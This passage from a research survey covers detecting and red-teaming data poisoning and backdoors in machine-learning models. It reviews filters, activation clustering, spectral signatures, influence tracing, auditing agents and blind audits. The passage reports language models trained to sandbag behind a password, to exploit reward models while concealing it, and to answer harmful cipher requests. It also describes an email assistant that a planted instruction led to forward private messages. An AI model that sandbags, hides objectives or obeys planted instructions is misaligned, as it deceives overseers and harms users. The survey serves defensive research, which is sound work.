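A developer who trains a model can search the training data for poison, and so can a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. TrojAI largely left this kind of search out of its tests. Finding the poisoned examples is often more useful than flagging the model, because the examples may contain the trigger and lead back to whoever supplied them. The developer may also find them before paying for training. But the developer does not know what a poisoned example looks like, and many datasets are far too large for people to read.

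### Checks that need only the data

The simplest check is to record who supplied each file and use only trusted suppliers. A developer can also detect later changes to a file by comparing hashes, which are short strings calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash. If the publisher of a list of web images includes a hash for each one, the developer can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its images. But the check also discards images that a website has merely resized, and it misses poison that was present before the publisher calculated the hashes, including any added by a dishonest supplier.

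Filters for duplicates and unusual words check the content instead. An attacker who plants a fixed trigger usually has to repeat it, so removing near-identical examples may remove some of the poison. A word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in an ordinary reference dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried one on data whose poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. A version given more information flagged nothing in a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, which relied on what a model would infer from the examples rather than on a strange word.

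Outlier filters score how far each example lies from the rest, so they need some idea of what is normal. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out that earlier filters became much less effective without a trusted clean dataset to provide it. Filtering raw images is also difficult because photographs of birds, for example, differ so much from one another that a small coloured mark barely affects an image's score. When Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) applied the method from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* directly to the pixels, the backdoor's signal was too weak to detect.

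### Using the trained network to sort its own data

The same poisoned images are easier to separate inside a network trained on them. The trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so training strengthens the network's response to it. The defender therefore trains a network on the suspect data, then looks at how it represents each example.

In Activation Clustering, the defender records the activity of the last hidden layer for every training example, sorts the records by label and compresses each one to a few numbers. A clustering program then divides each class into two groups. In a poisoned speed-limit class, the real speed-limit signs should end up in one group and the relabelled stop signs in the other. The program always makes two groups, though, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

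- **Size.** Clean classes tend to split roughly in half. A class with 10% poison tends to split 90 to 10.
- **Fit.** If an example's average distance is a to its own group and b to the other, its silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A class that averages more than about 0.10 to 0.15 is suspicious.
- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and uses it to classify that group. If the new network labels 10 of 100 "speed-limit" signs as speed limits and 85 as stop signs, the ratio is 10/85, or about 0.12. Anything below 1 suggests false labels.

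None of these tests requires trusted data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with digits, traffic signs and film reviews, clustering separated poisoned from clean examples more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who controls about half of a class could pass the size test, and the retraining test should fail on clean-label poison, because the new network's predictions would match the labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clustering fails on subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

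Tran and colleagues look for one direction in which the poisoned examples stand apart. Let R(xᵢ) be the list of numbers with which the network represents example xᵢ, and R̄ the average of these lists over all examples with the same label. The defender puts the differences R(xᵢ) − R̄ into the rows of a matrix and calculates its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the examples vary most. The outlier score of an example is

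τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

Suppose 90 clean examples lie at −1 along this direction and 10 poisoned ones lie at 9. The average is 0, so the clean examples score 1 and the poisoned ones score 81. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could plausibly have added, and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups almost completely if

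‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the μs are the average representations of the two groups, ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages have to lie about 7.7σ apart. With 1%, the distance rises to about 24.5σ. The method can also work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a little poison is harder to find than a lot. A little can be enough for the attacker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that always succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned.

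In each test, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which have 5,000 images each. Some of the triggers were single pixels, which defeat Activation Clustering. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 experiments in their main results. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%. The network had learned that backdoor least well, and fewer poisoned images tended to remain after filtering when the trigger worked more reliably.

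These are good results for cleaning a dataset, but they do not show that the method can detect whether a dataset has been poisoned. With an assumed limit of 250 poisoned images, the filter removes 375 from each class, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of those are clean, and the filter would remove just as many if none were poisoned. The network's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer could filter every dataset as a precaution, but an investigator would learn little from a list of mostly clean images.

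The method also relies on the network's representations of poisoned images differing from those of clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that are correctly labeled and don't show the trigger. In its tests, the spectral method had an advantage because it was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images. It flagged 135 images, or 15% of that class, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 15 of the poisoned images, so in those cases their representations must have been less unusual than those of many clean images.

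### Working back from a known failure

A developer who has already seen an attack succeed has a much better clue than a general idea of what is odd. An influence estimate is a calculation of how much one training example contributed to one particular answer. Suppose a model gives input x the attacker's label. If the developer removed training example z, the model's error with respect to that label would rise by about

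(1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where n is the number of training examples, ∇L describes how the error on an example changes with the model's parameters, and H is a matrix of second derivatives for the whole training set. A large positive value means that z helped to produce the wrong answer. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so even a model with a million parameters gives a matrix with a trillion entries.

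Influence estimates take a lot of computation, and they are also poorly suited to finding poison. If 500 images teach a network the same trigger, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used influence estimates to trace a BadNets attack on a CIFAR-10 network. Both precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples flagged) stayed below 69%. For a network trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

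Shan and colleagues therefore trace groups of examples. Their program sorts the training data into clusters by how the examples affect the model's parameters. It then makes the model "unlearn" a cluster, which approximates retraining without it but takes less compute. If the wrong answer does not depend on the cluster, the program rules that cluster out. It then divides the remaining data again and repeats until only the examples responsible for the wrong answer are left.

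Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. In three of these, the poisoned data had correct labels. At those rates, a search for 500 poisoned examples would find 484 and wrongly flag about eight others. Shan and colleagues stress precision because a false alarm may mean accusing an honest supplier. They also adapted four existing defences to the task, including Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse. Some worked on simple attacks, but all failed on stronger ones.

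These numbers look far better than those of most detectors, but the tracing program starts with much more information. It has the complete training data, the model and an input on which the attack has worked. It also assumes that the attacker poisoned no more than half of the data. In practice, a misclassification may have nothing to do with poison, because models make ordinary mistakes and attackers can fool clean models by altering the input. Shan and colleagues discuss how their program might recognise such cases but leave a full study for later.

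The program identifies training examples, so the developer still needs records of who supplied them. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, so nobody can inspect the examples centrally. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to this setting and looks for the participants responsible for the poisoning.

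### Poison that looks harmless to a reviewer

A language model can read far more training text than a person can, and it can look for suspicious meaning as well as suspicious words. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini for this. In its basic form, the reviewer read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed examples that matched them. It caught every "BadMagick" example and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. An informed version, which received a full description of the attack, also caught every poisoned example in the Israeli dishes dataset, which had defeated the word filter. In another test, a stronger model, GPT-5, received the codebook for messages hidden in ordinary multiple-choice answers. It removed all 1,035 coded examples and none of the 1,035 clean ones.

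The same defences failed on Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues developed themselves. It makes a model favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, although the training data appears only to teach the model to answer briefly. No word filter or language-model reviewer flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic reviewer flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of them, a lower rate than the 7.8% it flagged in a clean dataset.

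Draganov and colleagues tried 11 treatments of the data, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. After each treatment, they trained a model on what was left and asked it in 50 different ways to name its favourite leader, country and so on. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject. "Informed" means the defender knew the attack and its subject.

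| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model reviewer, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewording of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Activation Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
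| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With 50 questions per figure, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points between two treatments could easily be chance. By that standard, most of the filters did no better than random deletion. On this model, having another model reword every answer cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of rewording marginal, which understates these reductions. Rewording did not help at all for the UK, so a developer could not rely on it, but it was a better defence than trying to pick out the bad examples, except for Stalin, where the classifier succeeded.

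The failure of Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures in these tests is only limited evidence against them. Both methods search for a poisoned minority, but the datasets were entirely poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare against. Draganov and colleagues also took the representations from a general-purpose text encoder. Spectral Signatures, developed by Tran and colleagues, needs representations from a network that has learned from the poisoned data, because that training is what separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

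This objection does not apply to the informed reviewer or the classifier, since neither needs most of the data to be clean. The classifier had trained on examples of the poison for all four subjects, yet it could tell clean data and the four kinds of poison apart only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version of the attack in which half of the data was clean, and it survived both the informed reviewer and rewording.

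The attack needs a large share of the training data. Its strength depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, and in one comparison, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Other researchers have planted backdoors with a small, fixed number of documents. This attack is therefore most dangerous to a developer who takes a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier. Draganov and colleagues looked at the examples and saw nothing wrong, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

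### Auditing a customer's fine-tuning job

Companies that sell access to language models often let customers fine-tune the models on their own data. A customer may be an attacker who uses harmless-looking examples to train a model to answer dangerous questions. The company has unusually good evidence of such an attack, because it holds the uploaded data, the original model and the fine-tuned one.

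In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model set up to investigate on its own. It could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, run Python and measure how often a model answered harmful requests. It could also tailor the harmful-request test to the suspected attack, such as by adding a trigger to every request. Each audit lasted about 20 steps and ended with a risk score from 0 to 10.

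Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. Ordinary content filters had passed all the attackers' datasets. The table shows how often the auditor flagged the malicious jobs at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% | 5% | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
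| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and tailored tests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All of these, plus summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

When the auditor could only question the models, it did little better than guessing, because many of the fine-tuned models behave well until prompted in a particular way. Running only a standard set of harmful requests worked better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.761, but at a 1% false positive rate it flagged only 19.4% of the audits of malicious jobs. The training data could show the auditor how to prompt a model. In one case, the attacker had taught a model to answer harmful questions written in a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples, used it to ask for something dangerous, and decoded the reply. When only 1% of the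 examples were harmful, reading a few training examples was not enough, and the auditor needed the summary of the whole dataset.

The headline result of 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate is fragile. The five harmless jobs give 100 audits, so a 1% rate is a single false alarm. Raising the threshold to avoid that alarm cuts detection with the full set of tools to 6.2%. The 100 audits also cover only five datasets, so they represent little of the variety of harmless jobs a company receives. Two results with fewer tools are more reassuring. Audits using data, questions and tailored tests detected 45.3% with no false alarms. When a lead auditor reviewed ten separate audits that had used only data and questions, detection was 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

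If one job in a thousand were malicious, only about 5% of the alarms would be right, even if both headline rates held in practice. But some of the false alarms in the trial had a real basis. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues count a high score for such a model as an error because its training data was harmless. A company that cares about safety might want the alarm anyway, though an investigator looking for an attacker would not.

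The auditor was worst at detecting an attack that used lists of numbers to teach a model bad behaviour. When it did flag this attack, it often did so because instructions such as "just the numbers" resembled a known trick for getting round safeguards. The verdict was right in those cases, but the explanation would probably have misled anyone trying to find out what had happened.

An attacker could also try to influence the auditor by adding a statement to the dataset that the data is harmless. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed. The auditor may also miss correctly labeled poison and triggers based on meaning.

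### Searching for a behaviour that nobody has described

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team searches for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such exercise. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal this. An objective like this has no fixed phrase or reply for a scanner to recover. Four human teams investigated the model, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who later released a copy for other researchers in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

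According to Lamerton and Roger's (2026) summary of the results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. But auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate features that a person can try to interpret. In Lamerton and Roger's own experiments, auditors who could only converse with a model rarely uncovered its hidden loyalty, while a language model that reviewed the training data could pick out poisoned examples.

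Talking to a model can be enough to detect poisoning when the planted behaviour is always present. Draganov and colleagues trained a model to favour Reagan, then asked it direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was. A second model judged that "something is off" in 100% of these tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, a program that holds longer conversations with a suspect model, barely distinguished the two. Direct questions did much worse when the attitude appeared only after a trigger, because the auditor would have had to mention the trigger by chance.

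Anthropic's teams could not falsely accuse a clean model because, as Egler and colleagues point out, the model they received really did have something wrong with it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, removed that certainty in an exercise it published in December 2025. The exercise tested for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests of ability, rather than data poisoning. The red team had trained some models to sandbag unless the input contained a password, so the hidden behaviour worked like a backdoor in reverse.

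In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were honest, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. After up to 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

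Removing the behaviour was easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. With one blue team and so few models, the exercise was too small to estimate a detection rate, but it shows that an audit can fail badly when someone has deliberately made the clean models look suspicious.

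Entrants in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had labelled networks, a good idea of the attacks and many test networks to compare. An auditor may have one model, no labelled examples from the people who made it and no description of the hidden behaviour. Blind audits are useful evidence, even though they cover so few models, because the auditor's position is closer to that of a company that suspects a real attack.

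Auditors in these exercises still have an advantage over that company. They know that a red team has been at work, so they have a reason to keep looking after the obvious tests turn up nothing, and to take small oddities seriously. That persistence could only help in Anthropic's exercise, but it contributed to three false accusations in the British one. A company that audits an ordinary model does not know whether anyone has planted anything, so when its auditors find nothing, it has to decide how much longer to search for something that may not exist.

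## Red-team exercises by governments and companies

Anthropic's auditors and the British blue team received finished models. A red team that attacks the training pipeline starts earlier, so it can test whether poisoned data would get into the training set, whether a model would learn from it and whether anyone would notice. Organisations publish very few results from such exercises, and most of the public numbers come from researchers who poisoned their own training runs.

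### Planning and running an exercise

A hypothetical delivery company uses an image classifier to spot damaged parcels. Drivers upload photographs, a contractor labels them, and the company retrains the classifier every month.

The red team and the system's owner first agree which data, machines and people the exercise may involve, and who can stop it. They tell one or two managers, who can keep an alarm from setting off a real investigation, but not the people who check the data. The agreement also has to cover cleanup, because a forgotten folder of poisoned photographs could end up in later training data, or somebody could mistake the backdoored test model for the real one.

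The red team then lists every route by which data reaches the model. For each route, it records who can write to it, who checks the data and how much of the training set the route supplies. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) maps the pipeline of a battlefield system for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and marks eight places to attack it. He describes three of these attacks as poisoning: altering the surroundings so that sensors record misleading training data, breaking into the database, and tampering with the model itself. Tampering with the model does not involve training data, so a team testing its data checks has to choose one of the other two.

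The entry point should match the attacker the red team is imitating. Uploading photographs through a driver's account tests the checks on uploads. Writing directly to the company's storage skips those checks, and if the company supplies the password, the exercise doesn't test whether an attacker could have obtained one. Some attackers don't need a password. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee report advising the US Air Force, recommends research on attackers who never breach the Air Force's computers but use camouflage and concealment to influence what its models learn.

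The red team adds its poison to an isolated copy of the pipeline. In the parcel example, the poison could be 200 photographs of damaged parcels with a blue paper star stuck on them, labelled "intact". The star does no harm, because real parcels don't carry it and the copy never serves customers. The red team keeps a private list of the added files so that it can remove them later and see which checks caught them. The copy needs the same filters, alerts and reviewers as the real pipeline, so that the defenders have a fair chance of noticing the poison.

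Next, the red team retrains the classifier on the poisoned data, and again on the same data without the poison. It should do both several times, since attack success rates can vary widely between identical runs. If the poisoned classifier labels 80% of damaged parcels with a star as intact, and the clean one does so for 15%, the poison accounts for about 65 percentage points. Without the clean classifier for comparison, the red team would attribute all 80 points to the poison.

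If the attack fails, the list of added files helps explain why. If a duplicate filter removed 190 of the 200 photographs, the company's defences worked. If all 200 reached the training run and the attack still failed, the company was protected only by the way its model happens to learn, and a larger number might have succeeded.

The last step is to find out whether and when the defenders noticed the attack, and how they responded. A reviewer might query the uploads, or a monitor might raise an alarm once the model is running. The National Academies' committee considers testing a model against every possible trigger intractable, and suggests that testers set off a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor detects the change. This works for attacks that lower a system's overall performance, but a selective backdoor's effect may be too small to detect. If ten of the delivery company's 10,000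 daily parcels carried a star, the backdoor could change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The company also needs to know how many uploads its reviewers query in an ordinary month. If they routinely query 50, one query about a starred parcel may be luck. Repeating the exercise helps, but only slowly. Even if the defenders catch all three planted batches, their true detection rate for batches of that kind could be as low as about 37%. The exercise doesn't measure their detection rate for other kinds of poison.

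### Measuring how much poison a pipeline can take

A red-team exercise that tests a single amount of poisoned data shows only whether that amount is enough for the attack to succeed. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) varies the amount to find the smallest that is enough.

Their measure is the resistance point, the share of the training data at which a backdoor starts to work well. To find it, they train a series of models with more and more poison and plot how often the backdoor works. They define the resistance point as the place where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to level off. For simplicity, they use the halfway point:

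A(p°) = (A(0) + A(1)) / 2,

where A(p) is the backdoor's success rate when a share p of the training data contains it, and p° is the resistance point. If the model gives the attacker's answer 10% of the time with no poison and 100% of the time when all the data is poisoned, the resistance point is the share at which the rate reaches 55%. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov print a minus sign where the midpoint needs a plus, which would give 45%. In their experiments they used half of the maximum. The choice makes little difference where the curve is steep.)

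A company does not know which backdoor an attacker would choose, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use one that should be easier to learn than any realistic attack. They cover 5% of each poisoned input with a random pattern and give all these inputs the same label. A larger trigger would be even easier to learn, but they argue that no attacker would poison data to use it. Someone who can cover that much of an image can often fool an unpoisoned model with an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to cause errors.

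To audit a pipeline, they train 27 models, raising the poisoned share in steps from 0.001% to 1%. They then look for training settings that make the backdoor harder to learn, such as a different learning rate or some deliberately wrong labels. The table gives the resistance point before and after this search. The example counts in brackets are calculated from the size of each training set.

| Dataset | Resistance point, original settings | Resistance point, new settings | Accuracy on the main task |
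|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 92.7% → 90.5% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | 70.2% → 68.9% |

Three images out of 50,000 were enough to plant the test backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model. For FashionMNIST, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the share of images needed as 0.035% in their table but 0.27%, or about 162 images, in their text. The table's figure matches the improvement they report.

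At the resistance point, the backdoor already works about half the time, and it may still work occasionally with a smaller share of poisoned data, so this point is not a safe limit. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a model that misbehaves only occasionally can do harm, for example in a self-driving car.

They also tested four more realistic attacks on CIFAR-10. A clean-label attack needed nine images, and one whose output varied with the kind of picture needed about 27. A single-pixel trigger needed 97, and a pattern that moved around the image and changed size needed 128. All four needed more than three images, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had predicted. This supports the idea that their test backdoor gives a lower bound, but four attacks on one dataset cannot prove it.

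The new settings raised the resistance points for these attacks by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. Larger increases sharply reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when the resistance point for the test backdoor rose about ninefold, and by 42 points when it rose about a hundredfold. The model also got worse at recognising things that were rare in the training data. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from that data, the more resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. This makes sense, because settings that stop a model from learning from a few poisoned pictures can also stop it from learning from a few cat pictures.

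An engineer can use the resistance point to set limits on contributors. If each account may supply only one image, an attacker who needs three images must have three accounts, or 16 after the change of settings. In federated learning on CIFAR-10, the better settings raised the number of dishonest participants needed from four in 100 to nine.

A pipeline with a high resistance point could still contain an attacker's poison, and the audit would not reveal it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that a backdoor already in the data does not affect their measurement, provided it uses a different trigger.

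### Getting poison into web-scale data

Whether an attacker can reach the resistance point depends on where the data comes from. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied how much it would cost to buy expired web domains that image datasets still point to.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular lists of web images with captions. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The captions are part of the published list, so the attacker could not change them but could pair them with different images.

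Carlini and colleagues also examined datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalised version. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot program will reach an article can edit it just beforehand. The researchers estimated that someone could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way if there were no other defences.

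The researchers did not poison any of these datasets, and they warned the maintainers. They therefore showed that an attacker could insert data, which *Mithridates* assumes, but did not measure what a model trained on that data would do. The two results can't simply be combined, because although a share of 0.01% is above the resistance point of the original ImageNet model, that model sorted pictures into classes, whereas developers use LAION-400M to train models that connect pictures with text.

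In a larger study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute examined whether the share of poisoned data is the right thing to measure. They trained language models from scratch on data that included poisoned samples (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). In the main experiments, the models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models were trained on more data, as is common practice. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest ones.

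Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a made-up tag containing the word "SUDO" and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the tag appeared. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 such documents and trained 72 models in all. They measured success by how much less predictable a model's text became after the tag. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250.

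Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and about 0.0035% of the smallest model's at its usual amount of data. Someone who assumed the smallest model's percentage also applied to the largest would expect the largest to need about 5,400 documents. A resistance point given as a percentage may therefore make a big training run look much safer than it is.

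The backdoor in these tests made models produce gibberish, which is about as simple as backdoor behaviour can be. Gibberish is easy to measure, but users would soon notice it, and an attacker could do little with it except make the model useless in certain contexts. Souly and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In smaller experiments, they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But those models had already learned to follow instructions, so the poison only had to change when they refused.

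Souly and colleagues also put the documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them where the developer's software collects text and get them past filters. Nobody in the study tried to find the documents, so it doesn't show whether a developer would notice the attack, though a filter for strings of random tokens might have found them easily. The study is still strong evidence that a small number of documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

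### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, announced in 2019, funded research on defences against attacks on machine learning. It also produced Armory, a software platform on which researchers could run the same attacks, including attacks on training data, against different defences. Armory made comparisons easier to repeat, but its tests used benchmark datasets in the laboratory, where the evaluators decided what the attacker could access.

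DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to carry out such attacks in the field. The agency's programme page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of military AI in operation as "largely unknown". DARPA wants to build a red team that can assess ground vehicles and drones likely to enter service within one to three years. It hypothesises that a red team with specialised techniques and tools will assess these systems better than one without them.

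DARPA's invitation to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides the work between three groups. Companies and other research organisations develop the attacks, and one organisation combines them into a toolkit. The blue teams provide vehicles and drones they have already developed. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage.

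The red team can combine printed patches or camouflage in the vehicle's path, digital inputs that mislead the model, computer break-ins, and electronic warfare that disturbs sensors. In DARPA's example of data poisoning, an attacker breaks into the store of retraining data and changes it so that the model does badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. Standard acceptance tests would not reveal this, just as tests on held-out images did not reveal the backdoor triggered by a yellow square on a stop sign.

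SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail their missions. The exercises include a working pipeline for retraining the models, and the red team gets no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance, so SABER tests access more realistically than most academic work does. The National Academies' committee had concluded that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed air force systems, and SABER could test that conclusion.

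DARPA's SABER exercise may show less about poisoning if the blue team doesn't retrain on the red team's poisoned data. In that case, it can show that the red team got poison into the database, but not that the poison would have affected the vehicle. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely retrain on that data. DARPA replied that there were "no guarantees necessarily", but that "we will test poisoned data pipelines".

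The programme's main score also has little to do with detection. Bastian, who manages SABER, defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C),

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range. The θs are weights that add up to one. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so that P is 0.6, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 2.

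Bastian wants R to be 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment. In this example, the red team could reach that target without slowing the vehicle any further by halving the time and cost of the attack, which would raise R to about 2.86. Poisoning may score poorly on time, since it has no effect until the blue team retrains the model. For drones, Bastian's slides put the failure rate under attack in the numerator of P. That would lower the red team's score when more missions failed, so he presumably means the success rate under attack.

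The formula doesn't account for whether the blue team noticed the attack, but DARPA says it will experiment with the stealthiness of attacks in each exercise, so it may record detection separately. Improving the blue teams' defences is outside the programme's scope, although the red team will give them feedback. DARPA has also excluded generative AI, so SABER won't test poisoned language models.

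In February 2026, BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop attacks in the physical world and take part in field tests.

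Neither these announcements nor DARPA's programme page contains any results. The plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. Depending on which contract the four months are counted from, the ground-vehicle exercise would have begun between June and September 2026 and would run into 2027. The public may learn little even then, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

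### What company red teams report

The AI red teams at Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA have published much more about attacks on finished products than about poisoned training data.

Microsoft has given the fullest account. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations. Their five case studies cover a model that accepts images and could be talked into producing dangerous content, a language model that could automate scams, a chatbot's answers to a distressed user, gender bias in an image generator, and a security flaw in a video-processing service. None of them involves poisoned training data. (Bullwinkel later worked on Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models.)

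Microsoft's red team came closest to a poisoning result with an attack on an AI assistant's memory. In a 2025 paper on how AI agents fail, the team describes an email assistant that stored information from messages for later use. An attacker could email it an instruction, which the assistant saved and later followed by forwarding private messages. This resembles a backdoor because the attacker plants an instruction that takes effect later. But the model's weights did not change, and the owner could remove the instruction by deleting the memory.

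Google's red team published a report in 2023 that lists data poisoning and backdoors among six kinds of attack. The report explains why they matter and how a company might protect its data, but it gives no figures for how many pipelines the team poisoned, how much data it needed or how often anyone noticed.

In security advice from 2025, NVIDIA's red team lists badly controlled document stores as one of the most common weaknesses it sees in applications built on language models. These applications look up documents and add them to the model's prompt. If too many people can write to the store, an attacker can add a document that changes the answers. This again poisons what a model reads while in use, but the same weak permissions could expose training data if the company later trained a model on those documents.

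Companies have good reasons not to publish details of successful attacks on their own pipelines, so their red teams may test training data despite the lack of public findings. But outsiders can't count unpublished tests as evidence that the companies would detect poisoning.

### Finished models or whole pipelines

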